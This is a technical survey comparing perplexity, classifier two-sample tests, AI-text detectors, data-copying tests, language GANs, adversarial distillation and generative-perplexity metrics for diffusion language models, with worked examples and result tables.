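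The second column comes closer to measuring fit to data, because these models had been trained to reproduce tweets. Even the best model's output was still distinguishable from human tweets, with a total variation distance of at least about 0.43 on texts of only a sentence or two. Part of that distance may come from the choice of tweets. The training tweets dated from 2019 and covered random topics, whereas the human tweets in the test were about controversies such as Brexit and the war in Ukraine, so even a model that had learned the training tweets perfectly would differ from the human tweets in the test.

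Pagan and colleagues found that training on real replies helped chat models more than base models, and made some base models easier to recognise. This is consistent with the results of Dawkins and colleagues, whose four models were all chat models with habits that such training could remove. Base models have fewer of these habits, and brief training on a small sample can introduce new errors.

### Fixed detectors

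All the accuracies so far come from classifiers trained on text from the generators they were tested on, or from closely related ones. Schools, publishers and websites instead use detectors that their makers trained or adjusted earlier on other text and that now run unchanged. Reports often quote both kinds of accuracy as if they measured the same thing.

Dawkins and colleagues applied four ready-made detectors to tweets that GPT-4o wrote after being trained on tweets. The detectors were between 49.4% and 51.6% accurate, about chance. A classifier trained on those same GPT-4o tweets was 71.6% accurate, so they did differ from human ones. A classifier trained on tweets from the original GPT-4o was only 50.5% accurate on the new ones, because it had learned features of the chat model's writing that were now gone. An accuracy near 50% from a fixed detector is therefore not evidence that a model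 matches its data.

A fixed detector's score can also mislead when it is far from 50%. Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector that uses no training examples, divides a text's average surprise under one language model by the surprise expected if a second, related model had written it. A low ratio counts as a sign of machine text, on the assumption that people write less predictably than machines. Dubois and colleagues found that its AUC ranged from above 0.99 to below 0.01, depending on the sampling rule. The lowest values came from settings so random that much of the text was nonsense.

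An AUC of 0.01 means that the ratio separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but the generated text was the more surprising of the two. A trained classifier would have learned to use the ratio in the opposite direction. When Dubois and colleagues trained their classifier on a mixture of all the settings, it was at least 95% accurate on each.

Even that classifier's average accuracy fell to 72% when Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC articles in the test with news from another source, because it had partly learned what the original human collection looked like. The 96% for plain sampling is still valid, since a two-sample test only tests whether two particular collections differ, but the classifier could not be trusted to judge other human writing.

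Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They removed obvious clues such as "Certainly!" and bullet points, then trained a separate detector for every combination of seven models, four kinds of text and six styles of prompt. The detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training text, but much worse on text from other models, prompts or subject areas. The two-number classifiers of Garcés Arias and colleagues transferred better, perhaps because a few general statistics vary less between models than the details a neural network can pick up.

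Asking a chat model whether a machine wrote a text is another way of using a fixed detector, and it can work very poorly. Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge short German chat messages, some written by students and some by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest models in any of these studies. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the four, and they identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, as machine-written. Simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on counts of words and word pairs separated the human and machine texts well.

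## Copied text, lost variety and the experience with adversarial training

A generator can write documents that each look right and still match its data badly, because it copies its training text or writes only a few kinds of document. Neither perplexity nor a classifier test reliably detects both faults.

### A program that replays its training documents

Suppose a program stores one million training documents and generates text by printing one of them at random. It gives each stored document a probability of one in a million and every other text zero. Held-out documents are almost never among the million, so the program's perplexity on them is infinite.

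The same program could easily pass a classifier test. The stored documents came from the data distribution, so no single document can be identified as generated, and the only clue is repetition. A sample of 1,000 generated documents contains 499,500 pairs, and each pair matches with probability one in a million, so a sample has about 0.5 repeated pairs on average, and about six samples in ten have none.

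The best possible classifier, with access to the whole list, would be right almost every time. A trained classifier has access only to the documents in its training part, so it can do no better than to label the generated documents from that part as generated and everything else as real. If the program stores N documents and the training part contains n generated ones, the classifier correctly labels a share of about 1 − e^(−n/N) of the generated test documents. The table gives the results for n = 10,000.

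| Documents in the store | Generated test documents recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 50.5% |

A classifier therefore quickly detects a copier with a small store but barely detects one with a large store. Counting repeats takes less computation. A sample of 5,000 documents from the largest store would contain about 12 matching pairs, while 5,000 real documents would normally contain none. But the count would miss copies with a few words changed.

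The program's perplexity is infinite only because it does nothing except copy. Suppose a model copies a stored document half of the time and otherwise draws from P exactly. It gives every held-out document half its true probability, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the document's loss. Over 1,000 tokens, that raises perplexity from 20.000 to 20.014. A classifier test on 1,000 documents would not detect this model either, so a model that copies half of its output can pass both tests.

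### Testing for copies with the training set

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, bring in the training set as a third sample. Their idea is that generated examples should be no closer to the training data than new real examples are. The test has three steps:

1. For each of n held-out examples and m generated ones, the evaluator finds the distance to the nearest training example.
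2. The evaluator compares every held-out example with every generated one and counts the pairs in which the generated example is farther from the training data. This count is U.
3. Without copying, U should be about half of the mn pairs. The evaluator converts the difference into standard deviations: z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A value far below zero indicates copying, while one far above zero indicates a poor fit, in which the model's examples lie too far from the data.

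With 1,000 held-out and 1,000 generated documents, the program that only replays training documents has U = 0 and z = −38.7. The model that copies half of the time has U = 250,000 and z = −19.4. Even a model that copies one document in ten has z = −3.9. The test can detect copying with so few documents because it compares each one with the training set, so the generator doesn't have to repeat itself within the sample.

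The two faults can cancel out. If half of a model's documents are copies and the other half are gibberish, farther from the training data than any real document, U is again half of the pairs and z is zero. Meehan and colleagues reduce this risk by sorting the examples into clusters, computing z within each cluster and averaging. This does not help when copies and bad examples fall in the same cluster. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) reports that the older test missed some mixtures of this kind, while a method that examines each training example separately detected them all.

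Meehan and colleagues also tested how a two-sample test responds to copying. They generated handwritten digits from models that place a small bell curve around each training image, so a narrower curve means closer copying. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's nearest-neighbour classifier produced its best scores, those closest to 50%, for the models that copied most. The test compared 10,000 generated images with only 10,000 of the training images, so the originals of most copies were missing.

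All of these experiments used images or artificial data. For text, the result would depend on how the evaluator measures distance. Counting shared word sequences finds quotations but misses close paraphrases, and comparing embeddings may not distinguish a paraphrase from an independent document on the same subject. The test also requires the training set, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

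### Training a generator to fool a classifier

Between about 2017 and 2020, many researchers trained language models against a classifier, hoping to repeat the success that Goodfellow's adversarial networks had with images. This work is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the two measures, because researchers could compare, on the same text, models tuned to lower their loss with models tuned to fool a classifier.

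Adversarial training alternates between two networks. The classifier learns to tell the generator's current text from real text, then the generator changes so that its text gets higher scores from the classifier. With images, a program can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score and adjust the generator to raise it. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so most of the text models, called language GANs, relied on reinforcement learning. The generator writes a sentence, the classifier's score serves as the reward, and training makes sentences with high rewards more probable.

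This signal is weak, partly because one score for a whole sentence does not show which words made it recognisable as generated. SeqGAN, which Yu and colleagues published in 2017, dealt with this by completing each unfinished sentence several times and averaging the scores. An untrained generator also produces random text, which the classifier recognises so easily that its scores do not indicate how the generator should improve. Nearly all developers therefore began with ordinary likelihood training.

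In theory, the two kinds of training can coincide. If R(x) is the reward for text x, the training program changes the generator in the direction

Σ Q(x) · R(x) · ∇ log Q(x)

where ∇ log Q(x) is the change in the generator's parameters that raises the probability of x fastest. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, point out that with the reward R(x) = P(x)/Q(x) the sum becomes Σ P(x) · ∇ log Q(x), which is exactly the direction that lowers cross-entropy. The best possible classifier's odds are this same ratio. So a perfect classifier with this reward would only reproduce likelihood training, which supports the view of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues that the detour is unnecessary. Real language GANs used imperfect classifiers and other rewards, so their results could differ.

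### Language GANs against ordinary models

Early papers reported that language GANs wrote better text than ordinary models, but most measured only quality. One popular test used artificial data from a fixed network, the oracle, whose probabilities researchers could look up. They scored a generator by the average negative log-probability that the oracle gave to its text. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how to get the best score on this test without a new method.

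| Generator | Average negative log-probability under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The winner prints the same sequence over and over. Generative perplexity has the same weakness, since it also scores only the generator's own text.

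Caccia and colleagues proposed sampling from every model at many temperatures and plotting quality against variety. A model whose curve is better everywhere is better for any balance a user wants between the two. They built a GAN from the features of several published ones and tried 300 settings for it on each dataset, compared with 50 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model still had the better curve throughout on artificial data and on news, except that one rival, a method whose objective resembles likelihood training, matched it on the artificial data.

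Part of the news comparison used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in real text. Self-BLEU measures how many of them also occur in the generator's other output, so a high value means the generator repeats itself. These are the results for sequences of up to five words.

| Source of the text | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
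| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The ordinary model beats LeakGAN on both measures, but its BLEU of 0.32 is farther from the score for real news than LeakGAN's 0.27. A generator can score better than real text on BLEU by relying on common phrases, so these figures show which model better balances quality and variety, not which matches the data more closely. The GAN's loss on held-out text is stronger evidence about fit. It rose sharply as soon as adversarial training began, which Caccia and colleagues interpret as a drop in variety.

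Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, reached a similar result on 600,000 short sentences. They tried 100 settings for each model and retrained the best one seven times. They measured generative perplexity and a reverse score, which is how well a new language model trained on the generated text predicts real text. A generator that leaves out part of the data does badly on the reverse score. They also compared the averages and spreads of sentence embeddings, and asked people to rate 200 sentences from each model from 1 to 5.

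| Measure | Ordinary model | SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | SeqGAN, one reward per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under a model of real text (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 | 37.5 |
| Reverse score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Embedding distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.364 |
| Human rating (higher is better) | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.27 |

Real sentences were rated 4.27. The version with one reward per sentence may write slightly better sentences than the ordinary model, though the gap in human ratings is smaller than the variation between training runs. Its worse reverse score suggests that its sentences are also less varied. When Semeniuta and colleagues chose settings by embedding distance, the best GANs had the lowest learning rate after the initial likelihood training, so they had barely changed from the ordinary model they started as. Semeniuta and colleagues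 also admit that a program that replays its training set would get a perfect score on every automatic measure they propose. The reverse score can't detect the copying because it comes from a new model trained on the program's output, which in this case is real text.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained ScratchGAN without the initial likelihood training. Its classifier scores every word, and training uses very large batches of text to reduce noise. On news, ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154 per word, against 42 for an ordinary language model, a gap of 1.3 nats per word or about 26 nats for a 20-word sentence. But on Wikipedia text, it did slightly better than the ordinary model on embedding distance.

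As the developers argue, perplexity favours the model trained to minimise it, but that doesn't make a gap of 1.3 nats per word harmless. Embedding distance compares only averages and spreads, so it can miss many other differences. The reverse score on the same Wikipedia text favoured the ordinary model.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also checked for copying with a version of the three-sample idea suited to text. They measured the longest word sequence that each sentence shared with the training set. ScratchGAN's sentences had fewer matches of five words or more than the ordinary model's sentences or real held-out ones. This is good evidence against copying, but they note that the sentences were not always grammatical, and faulty grammar would also reduce long matches.

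Other comparisons mostly agree. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) found that likelihood training did best on measures that combine quality and variety. However, *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation* (2020) reports that its GAN beat a likelihood-trained baseline when there was plenty of training data.

These results are therefore stronger evidence against language GANs than against classifier tests. Caccia and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of training GANs on text, and the models were small by today's standards. A classifier can provide a poor training signal for a generator and still measure well how closely the generator's output matches the data.

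### Where people and classifiers disagree

Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019), in *Judge the Judges*, tested the evaluators instead of the generators. They used 12 generators to write product reviews in the style of Amazon customers, including four from the GAN literature and one ordinary model at three temperatures. Then they ranked the generators in three ways:

- 900 people labelled 3,600 reviews as real or machine-written, with five people judging each review.
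- Seven classifiers learned the same task from a mixture of real reviews and reviews from all the generators.
- Four measures of word overlap, including BLEU, compared each generated review with the real reviews most similar to it.

Individual people were right 66.6% of the time, and the majority vote of five people was right 72.6% of the time. People recognised real reviews well but accepted nearly half of the generated ones as real. The neural-network classifiers and one of the simpler designs did better than the people.

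People could easily recognise the GANs' reviews as machine-generated, but these reviews were among the hardest for the classifiers to detect. None of the seven classifiers' rankings correlated positively with the human ranking, whereas those of the word-overlap measures did, BLEU's most strongly.

Gârbacea and colleagues attribute the disagreement between people and classifiers to variety. The generators with the least varied output fooled people most and classifiers least. A person who reads ten generated reviews from a mixture of sources won't notice that one generator always uses the same few phrases, but a classifier trained on thousands will detect it. Hashimoto and colleagues found the same disagreement when they lowered the temperature of their headline generator. The classifiers' ranking is more relevant to how closely a generator matches its data, because real reviews are varied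 and a generator that repeats a few good ones matches them poorly.

The ordinary model at temperature 1.0 fooled the classifiers about as well as the GANs did. The GANs looked good mainly compared with generators that had even less variety, such as ordinary models at low temperatures. Their good result therefore need not contradict Caccia and colleagues, who found that GANs lose variety.

Two things limit the study. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been written by bots, which would teach a classifier the wrong distinction. When Gârbacea and colleagues replaced the true labels with the majority vote of their human judges, the classifiers' rankings moved closer to the human ranking. They also left out perplexity because they considered it not comparable across models, so the study doesn't show whether perplexity would have agreed with the human judges or the classifiers.

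### Adversarial training returns in distillation

Training against a classifier has come back in one form of distillation, the training of a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In this form, a company sells access to the teacher but hides its probabilities, so the developer has only its answers. The usual method is to train the student on those answers by maximum likelihood. *SODA* (2026) describes this method as simple, stable and widely used, but proposes an alternative.

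*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier instead. The classifier reads a prompt with one answer from the teacher and one from the student, and learns to score the teacher's higher. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours those that scored above the group's average. As with the language GANs, the method works best if both networks start with a round of ordinary training.

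The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. In the main evaluation, GPT-4o scored each answer against a reference answer it had written itself. The table shows results on held-out chat prompts for the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Model | GPT-4o score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student after likelihood training | 50.6 | 319 |
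| Student after adversarial training | 52.1 | 439 |
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 |

The adversarially trained student got the best score, and people preferred its answers to those of the other students in most comparisons. But it outscored the teacher it was supposed to imitate, so a higher score can't mean a closer match. Its answers were a third longer than the teacher's, which a classifier could use to tell them apart. The student trained by likelihood was closer to the teacher in length and shared more short word sequences with it. Chi and colleagues consider that kind of overlap superficial and argue that their student learned the teacher's general style.

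Chi and colleagues report neither the student's loss on held-out teacher answers nor a measure of variety, but a small experiment of theirs suggests what these measures would show. Like Theis and colleagues, they fitted a single bell curve to data with several peaks and found a similar contrast. Likelihood training covered all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated on those it could reach. They see this narrowing as an advantage, and it may be one for a chatbot, but it makes the student a worse match to the teacher's distribution.

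They also showed that the classifier must keep learning. When they froze it, the student learned within about 300 training steps to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens, which the classifier scored highly although they looked nothing like the teacher's.

A classifier that keeps learning can still forget the student's earlier mistakes. If a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the classifier soon trains only on refusals, and the invented facts may return without penalty. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, therefore fill half of each classifier batch with the student's earlier answers. The evaluation again consisted of scores from language models, and the gain was 1 to 2 points on average under each of three judges.

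Ma and colleagues report one figure that resembles a classifier two-sample test. Under the original method, the classifier picked out the teacher's answer from a fresh pair 89.4% of the time on average over 748 updates. If the student matched its teacher, that figure would be 50%. The classifier had already trained on the same teacher answers in an earlier pass, so part of its accuracy may come from memorization. A clean test would need new prompts and new teacher answers.

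## Diffusion language models, whose exact perplexity is out of reach

Computing perplexity requires the exact probability that a model assigns to a held-out document. For models that write from left to right, this probability can be computed with the chain rule. Diffusion language models generate text differently, and the exact calculation would take far too long. Their developers therefore use substitutes, and the most popular one can give excellent scores to text that readers would reject.

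### Many routes to the same document

A masked diffusion model starts from a sequence of blanks, for example 1,024 of them. At each step, a neural network reads the whole sequence and predicts the token at every blank. The sampling program then fills some of the blanks, drawing each token independently of the others. It might fill all 1,024 blanks in 64 steps, whereas a left-to-right model needs 1,024. *Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from random tokens instead of blanks, so the program can change any token at any step. Continuous models start from random numbers, gradually turn them into vectors that represent tokens, and convert these to text at the end.

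A diffusion language model can reach the same document by many routes. Three words can appear one at a time in six orders, and each order may give the finished text a different probability, because the network predicts each word from different neighbours. The document's exact probability is a sum over all the routes. With 1,024 blanks and 64 steps, there are 64¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign blanks to steps, a number with about 1,850 digits. For a continuous model, the sum becomes an integral over all the vectors that convert to the same text, and Franca and Tong note that no formula gives its value.

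Evaluators can still compute an upper bound on the loss by sampling a few routes and averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities. In the long run, this average is never lower than the true loss, but the excess depends on how much the probabilities differ between routes.

| Model | Probability, left word first | Probability, right word first | Exact loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
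| C | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2.68 bits | 3.00 bits |
| D | 1/7 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

Model C gives the text more probability, yet model D has the better bound. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) points out that how far a bound exceeds the exact value depends on how the model is built, so bounds are an unreliable way to compare models of different designs. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that two reported bounds are never enough to determine which model has the lower loss.

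The bound also depends on the evaluator's settings. When Jiang and colleagues narrowed the random noise in the evaluation of one continuous model, LangFlow, by 1%, the reported perplexity rose from 34.7 to 37.4, although the model had not changed. None of the other settings they tried gave a lower figure than the default, but this does not show that the default bound is close to the true loss, because the comparison would look just as good if the noise were centred in the wrong place. Averaging several routes before taking the logarithm brings the bound closer to the true loss. But if the program can only estimate each route's probability, random errors also push the result down, possibly below the true loss.

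If a diffusion model's upper bound on perplexity is lower than the exact perplexity of a left-to-right model on the same text, the diffusion model predicts that text better. If the bound is higher, we can't tell which model is better. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the diffusion model could be better only if its loss bound exceeded its true loss by at least 0.2 nats per token.

### Generative perplexity and its decomposition

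Most developers avoid the problem by scoring the model's own text. They generate documents and compute their perplexity under a fixed left-to-right model, usually GPT-2 Large. This is generative perplexity. If G is the generator, R the scoring model and L the number of tokens per document, then

ln GenPPL = −(1/L) Σ G(x) ln R(x)

Since −ln R(x) equals −ln G(x) + ln(G(x)/R(x)), the sum splits into two parts:

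ln GenPPL = (H(G) + KL(G||R)) / L

Ordinary log-perplexity is (H(P) + KL(P||Q))/L, where H(P) is the entropy of real text and is the same for every model, whereas H(G) is the entropy of the generator's own output. A generator can therefore lower its generative perplexity by producing less varied text, without coming any closer to the scoring model.

The language of four strings shows the effect. Suppose the scoring model knows the language perfectly, so that R equals P.

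| Generator | H(G), bits | KL(G‖R), bits | Sum | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.35 |
| Model A | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| Model B | 1.51 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 1.35 |
| Always writes "the dog barks" | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Model B almost never writes "the cat purrs", yet it ties with the perfect generator because its lower entropy exactly offsets its divergence. The generator that repeats one string gets the best score. For any scoring model R, a generator can get the best score by always writing the text to which R assigns the highest probability, because generative perplexity depends on the average of −ln R(x) over the generator's texts, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

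Measurements on a real model show the same trade. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) reports entropy and KL divergence for LLaDA, a diffusion model, on web text. As the number of steps rose from 8 to 64, their sum fell from 4.30 to 2.92 nats per token, which lowered generative perplexity from about 74 to about 19. Entropy fell from 2.98 to 1.68 nats, accounting for 94% of the improvement. KL divergence fell only from 1.32 to 1.24, while total variation distance rose from 0.45 to 0.63. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that most of the apparent improvement came from the text becoming less varied.

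Researchers had reason to be careful with such scores before diffusion models became popular. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took sentences from Wikipedia and repeated the last ten tokens of each one twelve times. The average perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 412 to 4.8. A few very short sentences with extreme scores inflate the first figure, but the repetition lowered the perplexity of every sentence.

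To catch this, developers now usually also report unigram entropy, the entropy of the token counts within one document, averaged over documents. It falls when a document keeps using the same few words. Real web text scores about 5.4 to 5.5 nats. In *Unifusion*, the smaller of the two new models reaches a generative perplexity of 97.8 with an entropy of 5.26. An older model reached a lower perplexity, 60.0, with an entropy of 5.01, but a sample of its text consisted largely of clock times. The low entropy gives some warning here, but unigram entropy does not measure whether documents resemble one another.

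### Untrained generators with good scores

To test how much the two numbers can miss, Franca and Tong built four generators that need no training, only lists of the most common tokens and phrases in a corpus. The table compares the generators with real web text and with Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Source of the text | Method | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
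|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | Trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Periodic | Lists the 400 commonest tokens in order, then starts again | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | Draws random common tokens, then repeats the whole sequence | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | Strings together common five-token phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-k | Draws each token at random from the 64 commonest | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

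The periodic generator prints the same list of words in every document, beginning with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". It still beats Plaid on both generative perplexity and unigram entropy. The list repeats after 400 of the 1,024 tokens, so GPT-2 Large can probably predict the rest easily by copying. With other list lengths, the generator had generative perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of real text, while its entropy stayed in the range of trained models. MAUVE, which compares clusters of real and generated documents, rejected all four generators.

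The problem extends beyond word lists. Jiang and colleagues chose one real passage from the web and copied it 512 times. The copies had a generative perplexity of 6.43 and an entropy of 5.74, compared with 15.14 and 5.44 for 512 different real texts. They also mixed 205 texts that repeated themselves with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated passages. The first group's entropy was too low and the second group's too high, so the average was 5.437, almost the same as the 5.443 for real texts, and generative perplexity improved by a quarter.

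MAUVE detected the collapse to a single passage, but it again missed damage within a text. When Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of every 128-token text with tokens from another document, MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.958. Generative perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2, so it can be better at detecting local damage. Yet doubling the spaces between words, which hardly affects a reader, cut MAUVE to 0.07.

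### Rankings under other measures

Franca and Tong also compared twelve trained models, eleven of them diffusion models, using 1,024 documents from each. They ranked the models by six measures that compare whole collections of text, including MAUVE and their compression method, and averaged the ranks. The table shows six of the twelve models and includes Self-BLEU, which measures repetition across documents.

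| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Self-BLEU | Mean rank on six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 0.050 | |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 0.047 | 2.58 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 0.048 | 2.83 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.051 | 4.00 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.044 | 5.08 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.077 | 5.67 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.545 | 12.00 |

CoBit-M has the best generative perplexity of the twelve but the worst mean rank. Its documents overlap with each other about ten times as much as real ones do. More sampling steps lowered its generative perplexity below that of real text but moved its output farther from the data.

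However, four different models came first on at least one of the six measures. The embedding model affects the rankings more than the distance formula does. With the embedding model fixed, four different distances gave nearly the same ranking, with an average correlation of 0.97, but changing the embedding model moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. So the mean rank is strong evidence against CoBit-M, which does badly throughout, but weak evidence about how models with similar ranks compare.

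Generative perplexity does measure something useful about ordinary models. Its ranking of the twelve trained models had a correlation of 0.90 with the preferences of a large language model that compared their documents in pairs. Nine people also compared 35-word openings, and they and the language model both put Plaid and ELF-M at the top. The people rated these two models slightly above real text. Like the human comparisons used to check MAUVE, these judgments can't reveal repetition across documents.

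### Comparing whole curves

Pynadath and colleagues propose keeping the two usual measures, generative perplexity and entropy, but using more values of each. A diffusion model has no single generative perplexity, because lowering the temperature reduces it along with the entropy. They tested three models at three sets of temperatures. The ranking by generative perplexity changed from one set to another, even though the unigram entropies stayed between 5.07 and 5.89 nats and no text was obviously degenerate.

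They run each model at many temperatures, plot generative perplexity against unigram entropy, and compare the models' curves at the same entropy or the same generative perplexity. The decomposition justifies this comparison because, if two generators have the same generative perplexity, the one with higher entropy must have the smaller KL(G||R). A model whose curve is better everywhere is closer to the scoring model at every setting.

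The argument assumes that the scoring model is a good stand-in for the data, that generative perplexity ranks generators correctly by cross-entropy, and that unigram entropy ranks them correctly by the entropy of whole documents. Pynadath and colleagues recognise that the third assumption needs the most defence, and argue that unigram entropy sets an upper limit on the entropy of whole documents. But a high upper limit does not guarantee high entropy. The periodic generator has the highest unigram entropy in the comparison, while the entropy of its whole documents is zero.

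Trained models can also break the assumption. CoBit-M has a lower generative perplexity than Plaid (19.3 against 20.7) and a higher unigram entropy (5.39 against 5.32), so by the rule for curves, CoBit-M at this setting should be closer to the scoring model. But the distributional measures rank Plaid third and CoBit-M last. The assumption is safer when two models differ only a little in how often they repeat themselves across documents, which an evaluator has to check separately.

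Even the curves may not show a single best model. Of the three models, Duo had the lowest generative perplexity at the average entropy of real web text, but CANDI had the highest entropy at the perplexity of real text. The curves also barely changed between 50,000 and 1,000,000 training steps. Pynadath and colleagues see this as useful for quick experiments, but concede that generative perplexity may be too coarse to detect what the extra training achieved.

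The divergence in generative perplexity is also KL(G||R), whereas ordinary perplexity depends on KL(P||Q). Suppose the scoring model is perfect, half of all documents are about sport, and sport is as hard to predict as everything else. A generator that matches the data except that it never writes about sport has entropy lower by ln 2 and divergence higher by ln 2, so its generative perplexity is the same as a perfect generator's. Its unigram entropy is also unchanged if sport and non-sport documents use equally varied words. Its ordinary perplexity is infinite because it gives sport documents zero probability.

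### Worse predictions and better samples

Even an exactly calculated loss might not predict which diffusion model writes better. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) took MDLM, a masked model from 2024, and changed only how it draws tokens. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9 and generated the random numbers with 32 bits instead of 64. The coarser numbers rarely produce the least likely outcomes, so, like the lower temperature, they make the text more predictable. With 1,024 steps, generative perplexity fell from 107.1 to 21.8.

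The same kind of change made the model's predictions worse. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 raised the prediction loss on held-out text by 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token in all 15 combinations of three trained versions of the model and five step counts.

The reason is that the program draws several tokens at once. If two blanks should hold the name of a city, the network may know that "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. When the program fills both blanks in the same step, it can still write "New Angeles", because it draws each word without looking at the other. A small example from Amin and colleagues gives the exact effect. Two bits agree 70% of the time, and the program fills them in over two steps, assigning each bit to a step at random:

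1. Half the time both bits fall in the same step. The program draws them independently, so they agree 50% of the time.
2. Otherwise the second bit follows the first, and with perfect predictions they agree 70% of the time.
3. Overall they agree 60% of the time, which is too rarely. The best possible classifier could recognise the pairs with an accuracy of 55%.
4. If the program sharpens its predictions until the second bit matches the first 90% of the time, the overall figure is 70%, exactly as in the data. The classifier is back at 50%.

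The sharpened predictions are wrong and raise the expected prediction loss by 0.077 nats, but the text they produce matches the data perfectly. Amin and colleagues prove that a temperature of 1 is almost never the best choice, even for a perfect network, when a program draws tokens in parallel. In 279 of 280 small random examples, a lower temperature was better. A diffusion model with few steps has no equivalent of plain sampling, so an evaluator can't separate the model from its sampling rule the way they can with a left-to-right model.

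Number precision may also explain why two published benchmarks disagree. Franca and Tong measured a generative perplexity of 110.5 for MDLM, while Jiang and colleagues measured 42.3, both with 1,024 steps. Amin and colleagues got 107.1 with 64-bit random numbers and 42.5 with 32-bit ones at the same temperature. The entropies match in the same way, so the two benchmarks probably tested different samplers.

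To check that the sharper text was better, Amin and colleagues avoided scoring documents individually. They prove that, for any two such scores, a generator that writes at most two different documents can reach any best possible combination of average scores. If each document is a point whose coordinates are its two scores, a generator's averages lie among the points of the documents it writes. The best averages lie on the outer edge of all the points, either at a corner, which requires one document, or on a straight line between two corners, which requires at most two. A more capable judge does not help, because the problem is scoring documents one at a time.

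Their alternative has a language model read eight documents from one generator, rate each for quality, and group them by content. The quality and variety scores both run from 0 to 10. With 16 steps, sharper sampling raised quality from 3.85 to 4.36 and variety from 6.00 to 7.57. Five different judges all rated the sharper version higher on quality at each of four step counts, though only 13 of the 20 differences were distinguishable from chance. No people took part, and the judges rated how good the writing was, not how closely it resembled the web text on which MDLM was trained. The result therefore supports the claim of better text more directly than the claim of a closer fit to the data.

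### Classifiers as a measure and as a training signal

None of these benchmarks scores diffusion models with a trained classifier, although the classifier two-sample test needs only samples and so works for them unchanged. The nearest measure is Jiang and colleagues' Kernel Text Discrepancy, which represents each document by GPT-2 Large's internal states. It compares the average similarity within the real and generated collections with the average similarity between them, and shuffles the labels to test whether the difference could be due to chance. Real text scored almost zero against other real text. A left-to-right model scored 0.017, the two best diffusion models 0.026 and 0.027, and MDLM 0.073. The continuous model ELF had the lowest generative perplexity, 7.30, but a discrepancy of 0.088. These figures, like MAUVE scores, depend on the choice of embedding.

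Classifiers have had a larger role in training. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* trains a student model to generate text in a few steps, where its teacher, a diffusion model, takes many. A classifier guides the training by comparing the student's text with the teacher's after both have been masked to the same degree. The student's generative perplexity was 62.2 with 8 steps and 18.4 with 128, and its developers report that entropy fell by only about 1%.

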